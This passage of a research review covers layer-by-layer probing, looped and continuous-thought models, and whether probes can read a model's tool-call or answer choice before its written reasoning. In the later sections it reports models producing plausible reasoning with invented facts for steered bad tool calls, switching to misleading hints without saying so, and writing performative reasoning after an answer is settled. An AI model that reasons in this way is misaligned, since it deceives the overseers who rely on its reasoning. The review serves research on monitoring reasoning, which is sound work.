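Their *change of mind* measure is how far $\Delta$ rises from its lowest point below zero, counting only the rise up to zero. If $\Delta$ falls to −2 and ends at +1, the change of mind is 2; if it ends at −0.5 instead, the change is 1.5. Their *time to decision* is the layer from which the model favours the correct answer through to the last layer. Unlike the hard decision layer, it can vary by question.

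Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as naming the capital of a state that has a larger city, or saying whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. In logic problems and sentences that ran against gender stereotypes, the change in the favoured answer didn't follow this pattern. That change was greatest in medium-sized models. On the capitals questions, OLMo-2 13B favoured the larger city in its middle layers and the correct one later, whereas GPT-2 favoured the larger city throughout and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout.

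Hu and colleagues then tested whether these measures predict how people behave. They recorded the keystrokes of 56 people who typed the capitals and the response times of 41 who chose between two cities. They also used existing data, including the mouse movements of 108 people who sorted animals into categories. As a baseline, they predicted each human measure from the uncertainty of the model's final output and its confidence in the correct answer. They then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the versions with and without it.

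Many of the additions improved the predictions, including when the baseline used a middle layer instead of the last one. But many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour explained almost none of the variation between questions. Larger models tended to predict people better on logic problems and worse on animals. Hu and colleagues count any Bayes factor above 1 as an improvement, though a common minimum for meaningful evidence is 3. The question sets were small (42 capitals and 19 animals), so some of the gains may not hold for other questions.

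A model's layers could predict human hesitation even if the model doesn't compare the possible answers. Chicago is probably mentioned much more often than Springfield in the training text, so early layers would favour Chicago based on frequency, and later layers would switch to Springfield as the model used more of the context. People may hesitate because Chicago is more familiar to them too, in which case familiarity would explain both the slow human answers and the late change in the model. Testing whether the model compares the two cities would require an intervention, such as strengthening Chicago in a middle layer and checking whether the model still answers Springfield.

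## Models that run extra internal steps before each token

Two newer designs let a model run more steps of computation before each token than its number of layers would normally allow. A *looped* (or *depth-recurrent*) transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token. A *continuous-thought* model runs whole forward passes without producing a token, each time feeding its last hidden state back in place of one. Both designs give a build-up more steps in which to appear, and some researchers call the computation in those steps deliberation.

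### Repeating the same layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers $P$, a core $R$ of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers $C$. For an input text $x$ and $r$ loops,

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

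The state $s_0$ starts as random noise, and each loop receives the previous state and the encoded input $e$. With 32 loops, the eight layers amount to a depth of 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so the model had to give usable predictions at many depths.

Ouro, another family of looped models, repeats its entire stack of layers four times. It takes in the prompt only once, as its starting state, so each loop computes $h_{t+1} = f(h_t)$. Training also teaches the output layer to predict the next token from the state after every loop.

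A made-up example with one number in place of the state shows what looping can do. Suppose that each loop halves the number and adds 1, which stands for the input, and that the model answers "yes" if the number is positive. Starting from −4, the state runs

$$-4 \to -1 \to 0.5 \to 1.25 \to 1.625 \to \dots \to 2$$

The number 2 is a *fixed point*, a state that the loop leaves unchanged. A state that starts at 8 also approaches 2, passing through 5, 3.5 and 2.75. When the state starts at −4, the answer changes to "yes" at loop 2, but the state takes ten loops to come within 0.01 of 2.

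Now suppose that each loop multiplies the number by 0.9 and adds 0.2. The fixed point is still 2, but the answer doesn't change until loop 11, and the state takes 61 loops to settle. This process compares no alternatives, so neither a long trajectory nor a late change of answer is enough to show deliberation.

### Settling, orbits and drift

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and measured the distance from each state to the final one. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point, some much faster than others. In one unsafe request, it settled especially slowly around the word "wrong", and the researchers describe such key parts of the question as "deliberated" more. Other states moved in *orbits*, for example at the token "3" in a maths problem. A few, which they call *sliders*, kept moving in one direction, and the model could in principle use that movement to count its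 loops.

Orbits and sliders were rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in the test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by eye, but the behaviour stayed rare under other settings.

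Blayney and colleagues also looked for convergence in models with random, untrained weights. Most designs that re-read the input in every loop converged, and none of those that read it only once were stable. An untrained model has learned nothing to deliberate with, so convergence on its own can't be evidence of deliberation. To explain the difference, they write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

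where $\mathcal{R}$ collects the nonlinear parts. Without $\mathcal{R}$, the state converges only if the *spectral radius* of $A$ is below 1. This quantity plays the same role as 0.5 and 0.9 in the made-up example. The researchers then trained small models with the radius set by hand. At 0.25 the model behaved consistently for far more loops than it had seen in training, while at 1 its state kept growing and its predictions got worse.

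In trained models, the results again depend on the design. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as settled if the last changes to its state are less than a quarter the size of the first. In the three models that re-read the input, including Huginn, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. The figure was 93% to 96% in Ouro-2.6B but only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, which Blayney and colleagues also found to drift without settling. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, so even the larger version might drift later.

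*Solve the Loop* (2026) introduces *attractor models*, which refine an initial guess until it converges, meaning that another step would hardly change it. The number of steps depends partly on the chosen tolerance, so it is not a measure of hesitation.

### Do harder inputs take more loops?

Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once the Kullback-Leibler divergence between successive outputs fell below 0.0005. On 50 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, it took 3.5 more loops on average for moral scenarios than for high-school maths. The amount of computation therefore depends on the input, but difficulty isn't an obvious explanation, since high-school maths is hard for a model of this size. Text might also converge quickly because it contains many predictable symbols.

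Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give clearer examples from Ouro-2.6B. They asked it to complete three prompts and looked at which concepts they could read in each loop:

| Prompt | What became readable |
|---|---|
| The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | "Paris" ranked first by the end of loop 1 |
| The currency of the country shaped like a boot | Boots and shoes in loop 1, "Italy" from loop 2 |
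| 47 + 38 | "Eighty" at the end of loop 2, the full answer in the middle layers only in loop 4 |

The harder prompts took more loops. The word "Italy" doesn't appear in the riddle, so the model must have inferred it. But these results come from a few hand-picked prompts.

Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no such effect on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. The number of times the top token changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the number of changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers in the problems grew from one digit to three.

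These results may be compatible. Wang and Reid looked for an answer that the model had to find without writing any steps, while Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text. Many of those tokens are routine, and a model that writes out its working can handle a harder problem by writing more tokens instead of running more loops. A fair test would compare easy and hard questions at the answer token alone, without letting the model write out its working.

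Much of the looping happens after the model has effectively chosen its token. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already had their final top candidate after the first loop. In those models, 73% to 88% of the change in the output probabilities came later. Huginn was more gradual. It had decided 33% of its answer tokens after one loop and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

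The candidates' scores can keep changing without affecting the choice. If every candidate's score rises by 3, the ranking stays the same, and if the leader is ahead by 3, a rival that gains 2 still loses. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, show that a rule based only on the size of the changes is too cautious for this reason. In Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, they could certify the final answer much earlier by also considering the direction of the changes and each rival's gap. Their calculation used the complete trajectory, so a live monitor could not apply it.

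Ouro has a trained *exit gate* that estimates when to stop looping, but it poorly predicts when the answer stops changing. Olszowiec and colleagues found that it signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top token had stopped changing. Popescu (2026) found in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that simple confidence measures often match or outperform learned gates.

More loops don't always improve predictions either. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy at predicting the next token of a maths prompt peaked at 0.605 and fell to 0.580 when the model ran two loops beyond its training depth. The versions tuned for reasoning usually did best after one or two loops. These results measure how well a model predicts the text of a prompt rather than whether it can solve the problem, but they count against the idea that each added loop is a further step of thought.

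### Intermediate results, in order or not

If a looped model solves $2 \times 3 + 1$ step by step, the 6 should become readable before the 7. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on Huginn, which ran 16 loops and was told to give only the final answer. It solved 19% of 2,000 such problems. The researchers kept 67 correct cases in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits.

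Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, the two swapped places around loop 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be reconsidering its answer at that point, but they did not test this. They conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought. The test could miss one, though, because it takes only one reading per loop, and four layers may be enough to compute both numbers within a single loop.

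The readings also depend heavily on the tool used to decode the model's internal state. After the last core layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while Huginn's own closing layers turned the same state into digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words such as "answer". An intermediate result could therefore be missing from a reading because the lens failed to decode it.

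Accuracy gives evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. Under strict scoring on GSM8K, Huginn solved 3.11% of problems with 4 loops and 4.93% with 32, and further loops didn't help. It solved 24.87% with written reasoning, so the loops were not a substitute for writing the steps down.

Wang and Reid describe a case that looks more like deliberation. They asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". They counted the layers and token positions at which each concept was among the main components of the model's hidden state. The count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked in loop 2 and then fell from 259 to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. Huginn wrongly answered "euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states.

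A wrong candidate weakened as the fact needed for the right answer grew stronger. However, "Italy" doesn't compete with "euro" as an answer, and the counts include positions in the reply itself. The counts also come from a single prompt and can't show whether the balance between the two concepts affected the answer.

### Interventions that separate deliberation from convergence

Wang and Reid tested whether the loops in Huginn accumulate anything by swapping the encoded prompt partway through for that of another prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 tests, the final answer changed to fit the new prompt, even when they made the swap at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. They also removed the input from loop 8 onwards, and the correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in one loop, then to chance. This second test is less natural, since the model never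 had to work without the input in training.

At least on these simple prompts, Huginn therefore recalculates the answer from the input rather than gathering evidence over 16 loops. It can complete this calculation within the last few loops. When "Tokyo" stays readable from loop 2 or 3 until the end, the later loops maintain an answer the model already has.

Changing the starting state also produces the results we would expect if each input has one fixed point, as in the example where −4 and 8 both lead to 2. Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from different random states and saw the same patterns of movement. In Huginn and two similar models, Olszowiec and colleagues added noise 50 times the size of the starting state, which had little effect on how often the models gave fluent answers or refused requests.

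A single fixed point doesn't rule out deliberation, since a careful person who considers the same evidence twice may also reach the same verdict both times. A more direct test would be to strengthen a competing answer in a middle loop while keeping the prompt the same, because a different prompt would change which answer is correct. If the original answer always returns, the loop is correcting a disturbance. If the competing answer replaces it and remains, and this takes less strengthening when the two answers were almost equally strong, then the balance between them affects the outcome.

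This test would be harder to run on Ouro. Wang and Reid found that each loop tends to rebuild the concepts it needs, so an intervention worked only if they maintained it through all the remaining loops. A brief intervention could fail for that reason alone. Adding random noise is also a poor test, because Ouro keeps the prompt only in its state. With noise four times the size of the starting state, Ouro wrote broken or unrelated text. This shows that it had lost the question, but doesn't show how it arrives at an answer.

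### Feeding a hidden state back as a thought

In *Coconut*, short for chain of continuous thought, the extra steps run across positions instead of layers. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, start with an ordinary model, GPT-2. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$, and $h_t$ the last layer's hidden state at position $t$. If the latent steps begin after position $i$, the model's input at position $t$ is

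$$E_t = [e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}]$$

Each $h$ takes the place of a token's embedding. After a set number of these *thoughts*, the model returns to writing tokens. Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps, a few at a time, with thoughts.

A written token commits the model to one next step, whereas a vector could hold several. Hao and colleagues looked for this in ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented categories. In one puzzle, "Alex" had four possible first steps. When the model was made to continue in words after one internal step, or "thought", its most likely first word was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a path through "grimpus", not "lempus". The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which explores several branches at once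 before choosing one.

Any ordinary model spreads its probabilities when it is unsure, so 0.33 shows only that the model had not settled on "lempus". The second thought can also attend to the whole puzzle, so it may have found "rorpus" without using any alternatives stored in the first.

Hao and colleagues ran controls that help separate the effects of the feedback from those of the training. In one, they replaced the thoughts with identical pause tokens, which add computation but feed nothing back.

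| Version | GSM8K accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no special training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Gradual training, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradual training, pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |

On ProsQA, where the researchers reported the search, almost all of the improvement comes from the gradual training. The feedback matters more on GSM8K, where it adds 10 percentage points over pause tokens. But more thoughts may not help even on GSM8K. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports 32.65% accuracy for Coconut with both 6 and 21 thoughts, though Hao and colleagues saw gains from increasing the thoughts per written step from zero to one and then to two.

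*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies the pause-token control to the hidden states. If a model without feedback has the same internal patterns as Coconut, those patterns aren't enough to show that feedback produced them. This is a sensible requirement for any claim about latent search, because the positions, the task and the training schedule can all shape the states.

Other tests give reasons for doubt. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that altering Coconut's thoughts affected its answers much less than altering written reasoning did. Their models also relied on shortcuts in the datasets. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of holding several alternatives at once only in models trained from scratch. Its experiments with Coconut used a single training run of GPT-2, so the negative result for adapted models needs repeating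 on larger ones.

A related method, Soft Thinking, feeds a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model. The input therefore contains several alternatives, but the model may not use them. According to *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026), a recent analysis found that the most probable token dominates the predictions that follow.

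### Compared with a fixed number of layers

Blayney and colleagues found that each extra loop often goes through much the same stages as a complete ordinary model, rather than continuing from the point where an ordinary model stops. In Ouro, for example, the early layers of each later loop move the state away from the output format, and the later layers bring it back. A rise and fall within one loop may therefore be part of a routine the model repeats whatever the question.

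Looped models are easier to monitor in one respect, because every loop ends at the same place in the network. A monitor can therefore apply the model's own output layers after each loop and compare the results directly. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of every loop readable, so a change of format is a less likely reason for a candidate's score to rise from one loop to the next. The attention heads that Olszowiec and colleagues examined also kept their roles across loops, so a monitor that follows a particular head would not need to identify it again in each loop.

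## Tool-call decisions readable before reasoning begins

A developer can give a language model a list of functions, such as a weather service, and the model calls one by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format for another program to execute. Many current models also write out their reasoning before making a call. Monitoring that reasoning is much more useful if the model chooses the call while writing it than if the reasoning only justifies a call the model had already chosen.

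In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) argue that models often choose before they reason. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks and recorded whether each response contained a tool call. In the first, When2Call, about 57% of the requests need a call. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or report that none of its tools is suitable. The second, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

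### Predicting the call

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool, with a separate probe for each of nine positions, from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one run with a tool call and one without, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the run with the call the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

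$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{call}} > s_{\text{no call}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{call}} = s_{\text{no call}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The earliest probe's predictions matched those of the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

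Even when a probe scores 0.90, the reasoning can still affect whether the model calls a tool. Suppose that half of all prompts lead to a call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%. A probe that only recognises which half a prompt belongs to will rank a call above a non-call with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and tie with probability 0.18, for an AUROC of 0.90. Yet one run in ten goes against the prompt's usual outcome, and only what the model samples after reading the prompt can explain those runs.

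The researchers suggest that the dip appears because thinking introduces uncertainty. It could also come from the choice of positions. The last token before the reasoning is part of a fixed template, so it is the same in every run. The token 5% into the reasoning varies, for example "user" in one run and "function" in another, so a probe there has to pick out the signal among features for many different words. The model may be no less certain at that point, since later tokens can still attend to the prompt.

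### Changing the call

To test whether the early signal affects the choice to call a tool, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states before runs with a call and those before runs without one. They steered the models by adding this vector to induce calls and subtracting it to prevent them. The next table shows the share of 100 held-out requests on which the model changed its choice at the strongest steering setting.

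| Model and benchmark | Call prevented | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The control was a vector of similar size that separates "true" from "false" in ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. It changed none of the choices, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But the control doesn't show what the tool-call vector represents. The vector might represent that one of the tools fits the request, which could also produce calls but is a fact about the prompt rather than a decision.

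The vector also seems to carry more specific information about typical tool calls in the data, and steering can apparently put that information directly into the reasoning. In one example, a user asked for an application's name and version, which none of the tools could provide. Under steering, Qwen3-4B began its reasoning by stating that it needed a weather function that was not among its tools, then recovered and made no call.

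A larger problem is that the researchers computed the vector just before the reasoning but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so every reasoning token came from a steered model. The vector may have changed the choice by changing the reasoning, as we would expect if the model decides by reasoning.

In the same experiment, steering changed fewer choices when Qwen3-4B responded without reasoning, which fits this explanation. On When2Call, the strongest setting prevented 49% of calls with reasoning but 18% without it, and induced 62% with reasoning but 29% without it. Reasoning makes the response longer, which gives the vector more tokens to act on. If the vector acted mainly on a decision made before the reasoning, it's not obvious why reasoning would make it so much more effective.

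Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that some early decisions are too strong for steering to shift. But if we take successful steering as evidence that an early decision controls the action, and failed steering as evidence that the decision is strong, then neither result can count against the theory.

In the paper's main example of rationalisation, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it can't play songs. With steering, it writes about the same mismatch but adds that the user may want the song and the volume function is what it has, then sets the volume to 100. In 58 When2Call cases where steering induced a call in Qwen3-4B, two language models used as judges agreed on how the reasoning had changed. They classified 53 as containing invented facts or intentions,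 and the other five as containing a constraint that the model acknowledged but dismissed.

These cases show that a model can write a plausible argument for a bad call, which is a good reason not to take its reasoning at face value. They don't show whether the model settled on the call and then argued for it, or whether the steering led it into a bad argument that it then followed. One could test this by first adding the steering vector only at the last token before the reasoning. If the choice still changed, one could then replace the steered reasoning with reasoning from an ordinary run and see whether the model still made the bad call.

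### What the prompt gives away

A *text-only baseline* predicts the model's action from the words of the prompt, without the model's hidden states. If it does as well as a probe, the probe may be detecting information about the prompt rather than a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, but their benchmarks need one because the prompts can give away the action. A person can predict from the Baby Shark prompt alone that a competent model won't call a tool. Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, which makes a valid call nearly impossible. The BFCL requests come from two collections, one where a tool fits and one where none does, so any difference in style could reveal the answer.

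A baseline that only counts the words in a prompt would miss whether a tool fits a request, because that depends on how the two relate. A better baseline for these benchmarks would have a different language model read the request and the tools and predict what Qwen3-4B will do.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for a related choice, which tool to call. They averaged the hidden states at the end of two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the nearest average. This often identified the tool a request needed, but a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, did about as well from the request alone. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder was 75% accurate, and matching by hidden states was between 43% and 77% accurate across three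 models.

Their steering experiment is cleaner than the one on reasoning models because they changed the hidden state only once, at the last token of the prompt. Adding the difference between two tools' average hidden states switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs across eight models, whereas random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. The state at that token therefore affects which tool the model calls. However, the prompt already contained the opening of a tool call, so the model wrote the tool's name next, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same change would still affect the call after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

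A signal can also be easy to read and have little influence on the action. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks from simple sums to calculations with numbers in the trillions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The models still called tools very often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

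The title describes this as the models knowing when they need a tool, but a probe that detects large numbers or obscure names would also do well on many of the tasks. Under either explanation, the probe has not found the model's choice to call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore trains one probe for whether the model needs a tool and another for whether it calls one. Whether the model calls a tool was also readable at most layers and positions, most clearly in late layers near the end of the prompt.

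### A choice that becomes readable late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used a text-only baseline and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about when a model decides. Their task is also a choice between acting and not acting, in which Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. The baseline was a simple classifier that used the conversation's words, weighted by how rare they are.

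| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Hidden state before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Hidden state 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Hidden state at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

A probe on the hidden state before the reasoning predicted the choice only slightly better than the text did, and the difference is within the margin of error. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe still did no better. The choice became clearly readable only somewhere in the last quarter.

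Mendi and Bent's method can detect an early choice when the model makes one. They also tested a version of the model that they had trained to give its choice immediately, without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicted that version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. This result matters because a probe may find nothing simply because it is a poor probe.

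Mendi and Bent also controlled for a shortcut in the data. Moments that called for speaking came from specially constructed scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. When they compared moments within the same type of scenario, the early score fell close to the text-only baseline. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe no such check, although their BFCL mixture could contain a similar shortcut.

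The late rise is less informative than it looks because, by the end of the reasoning, the model has often written its conclusion and is about to write its choice. The probe may be detecting either the written conclusion or the upcoming choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines this problem for answers given during reasoning. Mendi and Bent also measured the progression on only 196 examples and at four points. They mostly used three-line extracts, but in full conversations they found a modest early signal beyond what was in the text.

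Some of the evidence doesn't depend on probes. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the choices, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first half of the reasoning thus preserved some choices that filler did not, even though no probe could yet read the choice at that point. Most of the changes in both cases probably come from disrupting the usual format, because without reasoning the model speaks up almost every time.

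Before the reasoning began, the hidden state did contain the type of situation. A probe could tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, where chance is 0.20. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335, barely above the 0.29 that probes reached on shuffled labels. The model seems to represent what it has read before it represents its choice.

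The two sets of results may differ mainly because of the tasks. In When2Call and BFCL, the prompt often determines what a competent model will do, so a good summary of the prompt predicts the action. The decision whether to join a conversation is more open, so even a good summary of the prompt leaves it uncertain. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family. Running both models on both sets of tasks would settle this.

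### Motivated reasoning before it is written

If a model chooses an answer before arguing for it, a monitor would ideally detect this before the model writes the argument. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried this with multiple-choice questions and misleading hints. They asked each question once without a hint and once per option with a hint favouring that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer presented as the model's own, or a tag marking the option as correct. They call a response *motivated* if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, *resistant* if the model kept its original answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They used a keyword filter to remove responses that openly mentioned an expert's hint or a tag.

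Their nonlinear probes read the last layer just before reasoning begins in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. Linear probes generally did worse at this stage.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning and the answer. They left out the resistant responses, which are easy to recognise once the answer is known. The probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano without any reasoning to read. That makes them attractive as an early warning, but GPT-5-nano isn't a text-only baseline in the sense used above, because it judged the reasoning after the fact and didn't predict from the prompt alone what the model would do.

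A probe could also use a shortcut in this comparison. When resistant responses are excluded, the model always chooses the hinted option, and the responses differ only in whether it would have chosen that option without the hint. If the hint favours a wrong option and the model can solve the question, the response is probably motivated. A hidden state that represents "this hint is wrong" would therefore be enough to tell the two kinds of response apart. A separate model might also manage it by solving the question and comparing its answer with the hint. The test that includes resistant responses is better evidence, because the hint contradicts the model's own answer in those cases too, so a probe needs some sign that the model will switch to the hinted option. The difficulty of the question might still provide that sign, since a model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure.

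The dip in the tool-call probes doesn't necessarily mean that the model's decision changed, because information can fade from the current hidden state and return. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which option a hint in the prompt pointed to. For Qwen-3-8B on one dataset, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could attend to it throughout. The hinted option was often readable at the end even when the model didn't choose it, so reading it there doesn't show that the model followed the hint.

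### When an early signal is a decision

The hidden state before the reasoning is computed from the prompt alone, so a sufficiently good reader could work out anything it contains from the prompt. A copy of the same model, for example, would match any probe. This limits what a text-only baseline can establish. If a simple baseline matches the probe, there is no evidence that the model has done more than summarise the prompt, though it may have. A probe that beats a strong baseline shows that the model has worked something out from the prompt, but that could be the difficulty of the task or the need for a tool rather than a decision to call one.

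An early signal is a *tendency* if changing it at that position alone makes an action more or less likely, but the reasoning can still lead the model to a different action. Repeated sampling helps measure this. If a model calls a tool in 70 of 100 runs on the same prompt, the state before the reasoning can at most have made a call more likely, because all 100 runs shared that state. But 100 calls out of 100 wouldn't prove an early decision, since the model might reach the same conclusion through its reasoning every time.

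To count as a *decision*, the signal should control the action whatever the reasoning contains. Changing the state before the reasoning should change the action, and substituting reasoning for the opposite action should not change it back. None of these experiments included both changes. The tool-call signal in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B could therefore be a tendency or largely a summary of the prompt, and the steering results don't distinguish between these possibilities. The clearest early choice is in Mendi and Bent's retrained model, which writes no reasoning that could change it.

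## Telling a settled answer from the next word to be written

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it gives an answer. If a probe can read that answer from the hidden states near the start, the model may already have settled on it. But the probe may instead be detecting what the model would say if it had to answer at once, or the next word it is about to write.

### Answers readable early in the reasoning

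In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's answer is often settled long before the model states it. They studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

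The researchers tried to predict the final letter from the first part of the reasoning, cut off at many different points, in three ways:

- An *attention probe* combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with learned weights that favour the most informative ones.
- For a *forced answer*, they stopped the reasoning and asked the same model for a letter immediately.
- A *monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied that there was none yet.

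On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't.

To compare tasks, the study measured how much faster the monitor improved than the probe. If the probe stays at 90% while the monitor climbs from 45% to 90%, the difference over the whole response is 0.45. If both climb from 25% to 80%, it is zero. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the probe could detect this model's answer before the monitor could on hard questions too. Because the measure compares only slopes, it misses any constant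 lead the probe has over the monitor.

Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, gives the maximum saving as 68% in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*.

A correct early answer doesn't show that the model had made a decision. If the model has memorised a fact, it can output that fact at any point, so a forced answer will be right from the first token whether or not the model has settled on it. The probe has a similar weakness. On easy questions the final answer is nearly always correct, so a probe that detects which option the model represents as correct will also predict the final letter. The same doubt applies to *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso. Its probes predict the answer before any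 reasoning, at the position where Esakkiraja and colleagues decode tool calls.

The type of probe also matters. Linear probes on one token's hidden state stayed near chance at every layer and position. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a single token is unlikely to hold the answer at every point of a long text, whereas an attention probe can draw on the earlier tokens that hold it. When an attention probe succeeds, the answer can be recovered from the hidden states so far, but not necessarily from the current one alone.

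On MMLU, probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. The probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 became accurate almost immediately. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs, probe accuracy stayed flat until late in the reasoning. For the smallest model trained on them, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy began near chance. The full model has probably stored more of the facts and needs less reasoning to reach the answer.

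Some of the written doubt seems genuine. The monitor also flagged passages in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point. The results were inconsistent on whether the shift coincided with the passage, so such passages can't be used to tell when the model changed its mind.

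### Answers that arrive late

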